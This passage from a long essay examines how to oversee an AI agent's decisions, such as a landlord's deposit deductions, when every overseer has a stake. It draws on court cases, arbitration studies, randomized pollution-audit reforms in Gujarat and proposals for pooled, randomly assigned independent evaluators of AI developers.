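The reply is right that waiting isn't neutral, but a deployer can often make it more neutral. In the deposit case, only 420 of the 1,500 euros are in dispute, so the agent can return the other 1,080 immediately. If a separate account holds the 420 euros, neither side gains much from dragging out the dispute. The side that gains from waiting should not control how long it lasts. An end date like the Delaware court's also keeps a postponement from becoming a refusal. When even a short delay would do serious harm, as with the house purchase, the case for letting an overseer with a stake in the decision act is much stronger.

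### What impartiality can cost

Even where a neutral overseer exists, using one may do more harm than good. Vermeule argues that impartiality trades off against other things institutions need, particularly expertise, independence and the capacity to act.

The tradeoff with expertise arises because people with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about it. One of Vermeule's examples is *Withrow v. Larkin*, a 1975 case about a state medical board. The board could investigate a doctor, have charges brought, judge those charges itself, and suspend the doctor's licence. The Supreme Court ruled that this combination was not automatically unconstitutional, since banning it would have invalidated too many procedures that worked well. A developer's safety team has a similar double role when it investigates an AI system's failures and then decides whether to withdraw the system.

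Congressional pay is an example of accepting a conflict of interest to preserve independence. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, James Madison thought legislators were too interested to set their own salaries. But he also objected to letting the states pay them, because that would make them dependent on the states. Alexander Hamilton agreed: "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The final Constitution let Congress set its own pay by law, subject to a presidential veto. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment later delayed any change in pay until after an election. Members still have a conflict of interest, but voters can punish those who abuse it.

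The third tradeoff is between neutrality and the capacity to act, because a stake gives people a reason to act. A tenants' association will pursue unfair deductions because its members lose money to them, while a neutral office might let the complaints pile up.

In the book chapter *The Risks of Impartiality*, Vermeule (2013) calls impartiality a good "to be optimized, not maximized". In practice, this means looking at the protections already in place, asking how much another would add and what drawbacks it would have, and considering protections other than removing the overseer. Madison, for example, proposed that each house of Congress should need a two-thirds vote to expel a member, so that a bare majority could not throw out its opponents. Each house would still judge its own members, but a faction would find it harder to abuse that power.

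The best objection is that nobody knows how to weigh these goods against each other, and the people doing the weighing usually have a stake too. Vermeule concedes that such balancing is impressionistic and done "with ill-specified weights". A landlord asked to balance fairness against expertise will probably decide that expertise about flats matters a great deal, and may sincerely believe it, like the students in the bargaining experiment. An absolute ban on judging your own case is crude, but an interested person can't easily argue their way around it.

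Vermeule would answer that someone still has to choose the rule, and that a flat rule also has drawbacks, even if they are less visible. That seems correct for constitutions. For AI oversight, two of the argument's three grounds, independence and expertise, are weaker. Congress's independence protects the public, but the public has no comparable interest in a landlord's independence from review. An interested expert, like the landlord, can also give evidence without having a vote. The third ground, the capacity to act, is harder to replace, especially when there are thousands of decisions or they must be made within seconds. If a deployer does want to accept less impartiality, someone who doesn't benefit from that choice should approve it in writing before any particular dispute arises.

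### An insurer that judged and paid its own claims

Courts can also let someone with a stake in a decision make it, then review the decision more strictly. *MetLife v. Glenn* (2008) is a fairly mild example. The insurance company MetLife ran a disability plan for employees of the retailer Sears, deciding which claims were valid and paying those claims with its own money.

Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a serious heart condition, received benefits from MetLife for the first 24 months because she could not do her own job. MetLife sent her to a law firm that helped her claim disability payments from the government's Social Security programme. An administrative judge there found that she could not do any job that existed in significant numbers. MetLife received three quarters of her backdated payments, and the lawyers received the rest. To keep receiving benefits under MetLife's own plan,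 she then had to be unfit for any suitable job. MetLife found that she could do full-time sedentary work and refused to pay.

The Supreme Court held that MetLife's double role was a conflict of interest and that courts must weigh it when they review a refusal. Where the plan gives the insurer discretion, courts should still defer to its judgment instead of deciding each claim afresh. The conflict is one factor among several and can break the tie when the others are closely balanced. In Glenn's case, MetLife had profited from the finding that she could not work and then ignored it. It had also emphasised a medical report that favoured refusal and failed to give its own experts all the reports. An appeals court had set the refusal aside because of the conflict and these failings, and the Supreme Court agreed.

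The Court kept the deference partly because of the number of cases. It cited an estimate that plans of this type refuse 1.9 million people's health claims each year, while the federal courts received 257,507 civil cases of all types in 2007. Many AI systems will create the same imbalance, since they can make decisions much faster than anyone can review them from scratch.

The conflict counts for more if the company has a history of biased decisions. It counts for less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the company keeps its claims staff apart from people concerned with its finances, or penalises wrong decisions regardless of whom they benefit. Companies therefore have a reason to build safeguards before anyone sues. The vendor in the deposit case could do both, by keeping landlords' renewal dates from reviewers and by treating a wrongly upheld deduction as seriously as a wrongly cancelled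 one.

Several justices disliked the vagueness of the test. Chief Justice Roberts would have considered the conflict only when there was evidence that it had affected the decision. Justice Scalia argued that a reasonable decision is reasonable whoever makes it. If courts held a conflict against the decider, a trustee with two reasonable options would have to choose the one that went against their own interest, even if the other was better for the beneficiary. Justice Kennedy accepted the test but thought MetLife deserved a chance to show what safeguards it had.

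Scalia's point is strong when reviewers can tell whether a decision was reasonable. Often they can't, because the interested party controlled which evidence went into the file, as MetLife did with the medical reports. Roberts's rule would require proof of motive from the person with the least access to the company's records. For overseers of AI, the majority's approach seems better, though a deployer can make it less vague by writing down in advance which safeguards will earn deference.

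### Company directors on both sides of a deal

Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, normally presume that directors acted faithfully, which makes most business decisions hard to challenge. For some conflicted deals, the courts apply a stricter standard called *entire fairness*, which requires the people who stood on both sides to prove that the deal was fair in price and process.

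The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) recounts how this standard changed. In a 1983 case, a majority owner with representatives on a company's board had bought out the other stockholders. The court required the people who were on both sides of the deal to prove entire fairness, without exception. Companies then tried to imitate a bargain between strangers by having a committee of independent directors approve the deal, or by putting it to a vote of the stockholders who had no conflict. By 1994, either method shifted the burden of proof to the people suing, who had to show unfairness. In 2014, the court applied its ordinary, lenient review to buyouts by a controlling stockholder that used both methods properly. In 2024, it confirmed that other deals in which a controlling stockholder received a special benefit also needed both methods to qualify for that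 review.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature relaxed the rule. For most deals with a controlling stockholder, approval by either a committee or the unconflicted stockholders now prevents a court from awarding damages or other relief for breach of duty. Only deals that take a company private still need both approvals. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists similar alternatives for deals with interested directors and officers. A deal that meets none of the other conditions can still be protected if it is fair, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

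Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the new law six weeks after the governor signed it. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority owner for an asset connected with an Idaho wind project, which eventually cost $117 million. A committee had approved the purchase, but the board that judged its members independent had a conflicted majority, and the public stockholders had not held a separate vote. In February 2026 the court upheld the statute. It held that the legislature may change the standard of review, even for deals already made, because judges still hear the claims and decide whether a deal met the conditions for protection. It did not decide whether Clearway had paid a fair price.

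Who counts as neutral matters much more since the 2025 change, because approval by a badly chosen committee may now end the case. Before, it only shifted the burden of proof. The board itself determines that the members are disinterested. If a judge later disagrees about some of them, the approval still stands as long as a majority of the members the judge considers independent supported it.

For AI oversight, the older rule, which treats approval only as evidence, is the better model. Suppose the vendor sets up an internal panel to approve contested deductions. If the panel's approval ended the matter, the vendor could win every dispute by choosing the panel's members. Treating the approval as evidence avoids this and still gives the vendor a reason to run the panel well. Delaware's legislators were worried about expensive lawsuits, and stockholders who dislike the new rule can sell their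 shares. In a tenant's dispute over a hallway, re-examining the photographs costs little, and the tenant has already moved out, so they can't avoid the rule by leaving.

### A checklist, and the deposit case again

The cases suggest an order for someone who finds that every possible overseer has a disqualifying stake:

1. Postpone the decision, or take a step that someone can fully undo. Set an end date, and don't let the side that gains from waiting control the delay.
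2. Look for a substitute beyond the existing candidates, and keep a record of the search.
3. If there is no substitute, remove any stakes that come from bonuses or targets, then choose the person with the smallest stake left.
4. Require written reasons, including the decider's own stake and the best argument for the other side.
5. Limit the decider's powers to this case, and keep the result reversible for as long as possible.
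6. Review the decision strictly if anyone objects. The side that gained must show that both the result and the process were fair.

In an emergency, the overseer may have to act before anyone can look for a substitute, which makes the limits on their powers and the later review even more important.

The landlord can easily postpone the hallway decision. The agent returns 1,080 euros to the tenant at once, and a separate account holds the disputed 420 euros for, say, thirty days. Neither party can draw on the account alone. The landlord could also drop the claim, which may be cheapest if the hallway was due for repainting anyway.

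The thirty days are for finding a substitute. An outside arbiter is the obvious candidate, but paying one 300 euros makes little sense in a dispute over 420 euros. If the landlord asks two local arbitration services and neither can hear the case in time for a reasonable fee, the landlord should record both answers, because a landlord who claims in every dispute that no substitute is available probably isn't looking very hard.

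Among the people already involved, the vendor's reviewer has the smallest stake. The vendor can reduce it further by leaving the case out of the reviewer's hourly count and requiring written reasons for either result. The case should go to a randomly chosen reviewer who has not already confirmed the deduction. Some conflict remains, because that reviewer still works for a company that wants to please the landlord.

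The reviewer then writes a short decision that cites the photographs and the lease clause the reviewer relied on, gives the tenant's best argument that the marks are ordinary wear, and states who pays the reviewer's salary. If the agent made a deduction from all 150 tenants who leave each year, and each decision took six minutes to write, the total would be fifteen hours a year. That seems reasonable when the landlord keeps 30,000 euros a year in deductions.

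The reviewer may confirm, reduce or cancel the 420 euros, but may not increase it, change the scuff threshold or decide how the agent treats other hallways. The money stays in the separate account until the tenant has had time to object. If the tenant objects, someone independent of the reviewer should examine the case next and give the first decision no special weight.

At that point the landlord has to show that the marks go beyond ordinary wear, that repainting cost 420 euros, and that the reviewer saw all the photographs. If the evidence supports both accounts equally well, the tenant gets the money back. The landlord can photograph the hallway before every tenancy and keep the painter's invoice, so missing evidence is usually the landlord's own fault.

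## Bringing in an outsider: who selects and who pays

The landlord in the deposit case has thirty days to look for an *outside arbiter*, a person or body outside the dispute who decides it or reviews the decision. Suppose the landlord finds a retired surveyor who has never met either party and so starts with no stake. This tenant may never need a surveyor again, but 150 tenants leave the landlord's flats each year. Once the landlord has chosen the surveyor and paid the first fee, the surveyor has a reason to want next year's disputes, which only the landlord can supply.

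Welsh, in *What Is "(Im)partial Enough" in a World of Embedded Neutrals?*, calls people in this position "embedded neutrals", after the journalists who travelled with American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq and saw what the military let them see. Welsh sees a problem when the neutral has ties to only one side, and the other side did not choose the forum and cannot challenge it. Welsh does not object to a respected elder settling a quarrel between two members of the same trade.

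In one case Welsh cites, a corn farmer had to take a dispute with a grain company to the grain trade's own association. The company belonged to the association and paid it more than $26,000 a year in dues, and one of the company's senior employees sat on the association's board. An appeals court held that these facts, even if true, did not establish the direct and demonstrable bias the law required. Anyone who sets up a forum for disputes about an AI system should get the selection right at the start, because a court may not correct it later.

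### Arbitrators who know which side appointed them

In large commercial disputes, each side usually appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints a third to chair the panel, as *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* describes. A party can pick someone who already sympathises with its case, which researchers call a selection effect. Arbitrators may also lean towards whoever appointed them, whatever they thought beforehand, which is an affiliation effect. Researchers can't easily separate the two effects using past awards, because parties don't appoint arbitrators at random.

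Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to isolate the effect of being appointed by one party. They gave professional arbitrators a short description of an imaginary case and asked how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. Some arbitrators, chosen at random, read that one of the parties had appointed them, and the rest read that the appointment was blind. Among the 266 participants, those told that a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs onto the other party, according to Puig's summary in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Wolters Kluwer).

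The imaginary party could offer no fee or future work, so reading who had appointed them seems to have been enough to sway the arbitrators. The students in the bargaining experiment reacted similarly when they learned their side before reading the file. But arbitrators have a lot of discretion in dividing costs, and the effect may be smaller on questions with clearer answers. The arbitrator experiment also tested individuals, so it can't show how much one arbitrator's leaning changes a three-person panel's decision.

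Blind appointment is meant to remove the affiliation effect. It could work like this:

1. Each side privately gives an administrator a ranked list of people it would like to appoint.
2. The administrator checks them for ties to either side and asks if they are available, without revealing who nominated them.
3. The administrator appoints one person from each list. Neither side may interview or contact the nominees.
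4. Both sides pay the administrator, who pays the arbitrators, so that no invoice reveals the answer.

Blind appointment leaves the selection effect in place, since each side can still nominate a sympathiser. Florence Jaeger, commenting on Puig's summary, also doubted that the appointments would stay secret, because an arbitrator chosen for known views can work out who chose them once the arguments begin. The dispute-resolution body CPR has offered a version of blind appointment in its rules. The lawyer Thomas Davis wrote in 2017 that no reported arbitration had yet used it, and he expected difficulties with interviews, disclosures and challenges to arbitrators.

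Blinding would do little in the deposit case. Few tenants know a surveyor to nominate, so a surveyor who gets the case can guess that the landlord nominated them.

### Striking names from a list

Another method, *alternate striking*, lets each side veto the people it fears most. An administrator supplies an odd number of names, a coin toss decides which side goes first, and the sides take turns crossing out one name until one is left.

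Suppose the list has seven surveyors, numbered from 1, the friendliest to tenants, to 7, the friendliest to landlords. If both sides know this order, the landlord crosses out 1, 2 and 3, the tenant crosses out 7, 6 and 5, and number 4 gets the case. Now suppose the landlord goes first and knows the order, but the tenant, who also has three vetoes, knows none of the surveyors and crosses out names at random. Number 4 then gets the case only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the case goes to 5, 6 or 7, who are friendlier to landlords.

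Disputes between American investors and their brokers are handled similarly. Almost all brokerage contracts send these disputes to arbitration run by FINRA, the industry's regulator. For many years FINRA drew ten names at random from its roster for each place on the panel. Each side could strike up to four and ranked the rest. FINRA then added the two rankings and appointed the arbitrator with the best total.

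In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2025), Egan, Matvos and Seru studied 4,699 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded $33,600 less on a typical claim of $240,000.

Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 percent more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones, even though FINRA draws the lists at random, so leaning towards the industry should not help an arbitrator get chosen if both sides are equally well informed. In the 536 cases where the whole list was available, brokerage firms were better than investors at striking arbitrators who favoured the other side. Their advantage was larger when the firm had more experience of arbitration, and smaller when the investor hired a lawyer who specialised in it.

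Pay makes this worse, because FINRA's arbitrators earn money only on cases for which the parties select them. If investors can't tell the arbitrators apart, an arbitrator loses work mainly by annoying the firms. All the arbitrators then have a reason to become more favourable to the industry, and even a well-informed investor has to choose among them. Egan and colleagues built a model of this process and fitted it to their data. In the model, appointing arbitrators without input from either side raises the average award by about $60,000, and about 40 percent of that increase comes from removing the arbitrators' reason to favour the industry.

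The model also suggests that some popular reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder for appointments. Giving each side more strikes would also hurt investors, since the firms use theirs better. These are estimates, and nobody has tested the reforms in practice. But the reasoning applies to any arbiter who earns fees only when chosen, including the landlord's surveyor.

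Evidence on consumer arbitration more broadly is harder to interpret. *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) examined 40,775 cases filed with four large providers between 2010 and 2016. Companies that arbitrated repeatedly did better than those that did so once. But claimants' law firms that arbitrated repeatedly also did well, and in several settings having an experienced lawyer affected a claimant's chance of winning more than any other factor.

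The same two researchers later analysed 4,570 awards from the American Arbitration Association to find the source of the companies' advantage. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*, characteristics of the companies explained the advantage better than their experience of arbitration did. Large companies may, for example, settle the cases they expect to lose. A regular customer's high win rate is therefore weak evidence that arbitrators are trying to please it. The brokerage study provides stronger evidence on this point because its lists were random.

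If a deployer uses a strike list, the weaker side needs help from someone who knows the candidates. The tenants' association is a poor judge of the hallway because it is also thinking about future claimants, but those claimants give it a reason to keep records on surveyors. It could use those records to tell each tenant whom to strike.

### Taking the choice away from both sides

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds, the patient can ask an outside organisation to review the refusal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets minimum standards for states that run these reviews. The state or another independent body must assign the reviewer at random, by rotation, or by an equally impartial method, and neither the insurer nor the patient may choose.

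The insurer pays for the review. Some states may charge the patient up to $25, refunded if the patient wins. States cannot set a minimum claim, so even small disputes qualify. The reviewer must have no significant tie to the insurer, the patient, the doctor who recommended the treatment, the hospital that would provide it, or the maker of the drug. That list is a good model for AI oversight because it covers both people who would profit from an approval and people who would profit from a refusal.

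States assign outside reviewers in different ways. Under the Iowa Administrative Code (2026), the state's insurance commissioner assigns reviewers in rotation, and a reviewer has two business days to report a conflict of interest. Under the Washington Administrative Code, the insurer makes the assignment, but it must take the next reviewer from a state register and may skip one only because of a conflict.

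A weaker federal process covers health plans that fall outside the state systems. The plan contracts with at least three review organisations, then rotates cases among them or assigns cases by some other unbiased method. It cannot offer a reviewer financial incentives based on how likely the reviewer is to uphold refusals. But the plan still chooses the organisations and presumably decides whether to renew their contracts. A reviewer that often rules for patients could reasonably worry about losing its contract, even if each fee is the same whatever the result.

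The federal process has one feature worth copying. The reviewer considers the claim afresh and may reverse the refusal if the plan fails to send its documents on time. Under this rule, the insurer in the MetLife case, which failed to give its own experts all the medical reports, would have had less to gain by holding them back.

A deposit scheme could work the same way. A city housing office could keep a list of surveyors and send each complaint to the next one on it, and landlords could pay a yearly charge per flat. If one in ten of the 150 departing tenants complains and each review costs 300 euros, the total is 4,500 euros a year, or 7.50 euros for each of the 600 flats. Charging per flat is better than charging per complaint, because a landlord who pays per complaint saves money by discouraging tenants from complaining.

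The total is still high for disputes about a few hundred euros. A cheaper option is to leave most decisions with an imperfect reviewer and have an outsider check a random sample. The best evidence for this comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

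Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Laux recommends rotating auditors so that none depends on a single client, but the Gujarat system shows that rotation does little when every possible client wants leniency and can choose the next auditor.

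Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other half continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

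- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings again. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the second measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

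Under the old rules, false reporting was routine. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

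The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

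When the researchers surveyed the plants about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been willing to act on them.

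The research funder 3ie (2019) reports that in 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks for its own audits, and put them into practice in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't isolate how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and with re-checks alone, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency because plants could choose whom to hire. This argument is persuasive, and it implies that the central pool alone probably would not produce the full result. The pool also held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test what happens when the audited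 companies pay into it and start to argue about the fees.

The vendor in the deposit case could copy the re-checks straight away. A surveyor could examine the photographs from a random 30 of the year's 150 decisions without knowing what the reviewer decided. The reviewer would not know which cases the surveyor would see, so they would have a reason to take care with all of them.

### Outside evaluators of AI developers

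AI developers mostly hire evaluators the way Gujarat's plants used to hire auditors. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write that the leading developers largely decide who tests their models, what the tests cover, how long they last and what the public learns. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

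There is some evidence that fees did affect ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Lawmakers have begun to plan for *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues propose splitting the power over these bodies as follows:

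| Participant | Role | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Designation and oversight body | Decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, checks samples of their work, and can withdraw their status | Carry out evaluations |
| Fund administrator | Collects compulsory fees from companies, assigns IVOs and pays them | Decide which organisations qualify |
| IVO | Tests the system according to a plan written in advance and reports the results | Sell advice to companies it evaluates |
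| Company under evaluation | Pays the fee, and may object to an IVO that has a documented conflict or lacks a needed skill | Choose its evaluator or suppress findings |

IVOs would be paid as they completed agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Paying them extra for each failure they found would give them a stake too, much like that of the Ohio mayor who received his costs only when he convicted.

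The proposal has looser rules for assigning evaluators than the Gujarat experiment did. IVOs would bid for work, and a committee would check their technical quality before comparing costs. If several qualified, the fund could rotate the work among them or choose one by competition. Competition would give evaluators a reason to please the committee. That is much better than a reason to please the developer, but it still depends on who sits on the committee. Drawing lots among the qualified bidders would be safer and closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested. The fund administrator would also be only partly separate from the designation body, since it would have its own governance but operate within that body.

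Compulsory fees are an important part of the plan. American public companies already pay a fee by law to support the board that oversees their auditors. A voluntary fund is easier to start but depends on the funder's continued goodwill. Meta, for example, pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that the company has to top up.

People who write about outside evaluation often have a stake in it themselves. The IVO proposal's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and more demand for evaluation would presumably help such groups. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about its authors' stake. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. The research institute RAND gave this disclosure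 to its peer reviewers and asked them to look for signs that the interest had influenced the paper. The reviewers could act on the disclosure, unlike the students who knew their adviser had a conflict but could only guess how far to discount the advice.

### Shares, friends and desks inside the lab

Kalkar and colleagues require an evaluator to step aside if the evaluator or an immediate family member directly owns shares in the developer. This resembles the automatic rule for American judges and has the same gaps. It does not cover an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year.

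It also does not cover friendship. Few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced AI models, and many of these evaluators know the people who build the models. Kalkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups often share professional networks and have similar ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator with no financial stake may still overlook a problem because nobody in that circle thinks it is important.

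If everyone with friends at a developer recused themselves, there might be nobody left who could do the work. It makes more sense to disqualify only people with close personal ties and to add people from other fields to the team. An evaluation of an AI tutor, for example, could include teachers, who are less likely to know the engineers and more likely to notice when a lesson confuses children.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies, with privileges similar to an employee's and a chance to examine models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings soon followed, and they think these tensions threaten the evaluators' independence.

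Evaluators have complained for years about limited access and very short deadlines. Working inside the company helps, because they can ask an engineer what a strange test result means. But Welsh's comparison with embedded journalists applies almost literally to these evaluators, who see what the company shows them, spend their days with its staff, and need its permission to stay.

Publication matters because an evaluator who can report only to the developer can't warn anyone else. But publishing the full report is not always sensible, since it may contain trade secrets or instructions for misusing the model. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and publish a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The developer could ask for passages to stay secret, but it should not make the final decision, because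 it has the most to gain from hiding a bad result.

### What California and Illinois require

Kalkar and colleagues list four American states that passed laws in 2026 on outside evaluation of AI: California, Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia. Virginia's law only orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful there.

California's SB 813, enacted in September, creates an official designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show the state's Government Operations Agency "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but the law does not require developers or deployers to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

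Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July, will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. The audit must cover their assessment of catastrophic risks, and auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that decides who qualifies as an auditor.

So California has a way to approve evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them, while Illinois requires developers to use evaluators but apparently has no official list of approved ones. The phrase "financially independent" will need interpretation. It clearly seems to rule out an auditor who owns shares in the developer. If it also ruled out auditors who depend on the developer for their next contract, many existing evaluators might not qualify, and developers would need something like the pooled fund.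 If it didn't, Illinois could end up with a system much like the old one in Gujarat, where auditors were certified and owned no shares in the plants but still reported what the plant owners wanted.

Neither law would help the tenant. California's is voluntary, and the Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models, not whether a landlord's agent mistakes a shadow for a scuff. A Connecticut law from May 2026 comes closer. It creates a pilot programme in which up to five IVOs can assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. If companies are allowed to choose their evaluator, this gives them a stronger reason to look for a lenient one.

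### Why developers want to choose their own evaluators

Developers have some legitimate reasons, besides self-interest, for wanting to choose their evaluators. A useful evaluation requires access to confidential material, such as records of the model's training and safeguards, which a careless evaluator could leak. The work is also difficult, so an unqualified evaluator might raise false alarms or miss real problems.

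Kalkar and colleagues' plan mostly deals with the security concern. The oversight body would vet IVOs and their staff, evaluators would work in controlled environments that restrict copying, and an IVO could lose its status over a leak. The main weakness is that if the oversight body vets badly and a leak follows, the developer would suffer most. It seems reasonable to let a developer object on security grounds too, provided that it gives reasons and a neutral body rules on the objection.

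A pooled system could handle access better than the present one, in which an evaluator who insists on more access risks losing the job. The evaluator would list in writing, in advance, the material it needs, and an arbitration authority would settle any disagreement. If the company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The company would then have no passing result to show customers or regulators.

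Skill is the hardest problem, and money alone can't solve it. AI evaluators have no accepted certificate, many of the tests haven't been shown to measure what they are meant to, and most of the institutions in the proposal don't exist yet. Re-checks are also harder than in Gujarat, where two people could measure the same chimney with the same instruments a few days apart. Two skilled evaluators may disagree about whether a model would help a criminal, even if both are careful and honest. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including test cases with known answers in evaluators' normal work, which would at least catch careless evaluators.

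The leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a full round of bids for each model would often take too long. The fund could instead assign an IVO to evaluate all of a developer's releases for a year, then assign a different one. A longer term would let evaluators learn more about the developer's systems, but it would also give them more time to become friends with its staff.

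A developer that has to hire an evaluator before any fund exists can still reduce the conflict of interest. It can pay the whole fee in advance, as credit rating agencies agreed to require in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general. It can give the evaluator a contractual right to publish, with a third party deciding what stays confidential. It can ask a university or a standards body to pick the evaluator from a list of qualified candidates, so that the next contract does not depend on the developer's opinion of the last report.

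### Whether an AI arbiter would be neutral

An AI arbiter could review the tenant's complaint for far less than 300 euros, and it has no career or friends to think about. But the company that sells it wants customers, so if landlords choose among competing AI arbiters, each seller has a reason to make its product a little friendlier to landlords, just as FINRA's arbitrators have a reason to avoid annoying brokers. A seller can also affect every case with a single change, while each human arbitrator's judgment would have to shift separately.

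The arbiter's developer may have a stake in the dispute as well. If the deposit agent and the arbiter run on the same company's model, a ruling that the agent misread the photographs would be bad publicity for that company. The arbiter might also misread the photographs in the same way, in which case its agreement with the agent would give the tenant very little evidence that the agent was right.

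In experiments, language models acting as judges have also tended to rate their own writing above that of other models or people, though the size of the effect varies with the model and the task. In the deposit case, this bias could lead an arbiter to prefer the agent's polished explanation to the tenant's hurried email. Using a model from a different developer should help, and so should giving the arbiter only the photographs, the lease and a plain list of each side's claims.

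AI arbiters have a large advantage over human ones because anyone with access can test them easily. The housing office could submit the same hallway case a thousand times, changing only which side selected the arbiter, and see whether the answer changes. Blind appointment is also easier with an AI, because the office controls what information the arbiter receives.

Random assignment helps less if every arbiter uses the same model. When a scheme assigns human surveyors at random, strict and lenient ones partly balance out across many tenants, but a single model that misjudges ordinary wear would make the same mistake in every flat it assessed.

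An AI arbiter therefore needs the same arrangements as a human one. The housing office, not the landlord, should choose it, and the yearly charge per flat should pay for it. A human surveyor should re-examine a random fifth of its decisions without seeing its answers. If most of the surveyor's corrections favour tenants, the office should fix or replace the arbiter and reopen the earlier cases.

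## Combining overseers whose interests oppose one another

Many AI decisions are too small or too frequent to justify paying an outsider, and most cities have no housing office that keeps a list of surveyors. In those cases, several people with a stake could decide together. Whether this works better than relying on one of them depends mainly on whether they have *opposed interests*, meaning stakes that favor different outcomes.

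### Why more reviewers do not cancel a shared bias

Overseers make random errors, for example when they are tired or a photograph is blurred. They may also have a bias, which pushes their decisions the same way every time. If nine reviewers make independent random errors, averaging their answers cuts the typical random error to a third of one reviewer's, but it doesn't change a bias they all share.

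Suppose that 200 euros would be a fair deduction for the hallway, and count bias in steps of 50 euros. Two overseers lean towards the landlord (+2), so each would deduct 300 euros. A third leans towards the tenant (-1) and would deduct 150. The mean bias is +1, so averaging their figures gives 250 euros. The median, or middle, bias is +2, which gives 300 euros. A majority vote gives the same result, because two of the three prefer 300 euros to anything lower.

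Adding two more overseers with a bias of +2 raises the mean to +1.4 and leaves the median at +2. Replacing one of the original two who have that bias with an unbiased overseer instead lowers the median to 0 and the mean to about +0.3.

Averaging and voting need different kinds of balance. If the tenant's sympathiser had a bias of -4, the mean would be zero, but the other two would still win every vote. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. The tenant's sympathiser could lower the average to 200 euros by asking for no deduction instead of 150 euros, and the landlord's side could respond by asking for 500. The median is less sensitive to such exaggeration, which also makes it attractive for combining the ratings used to train AI systems.

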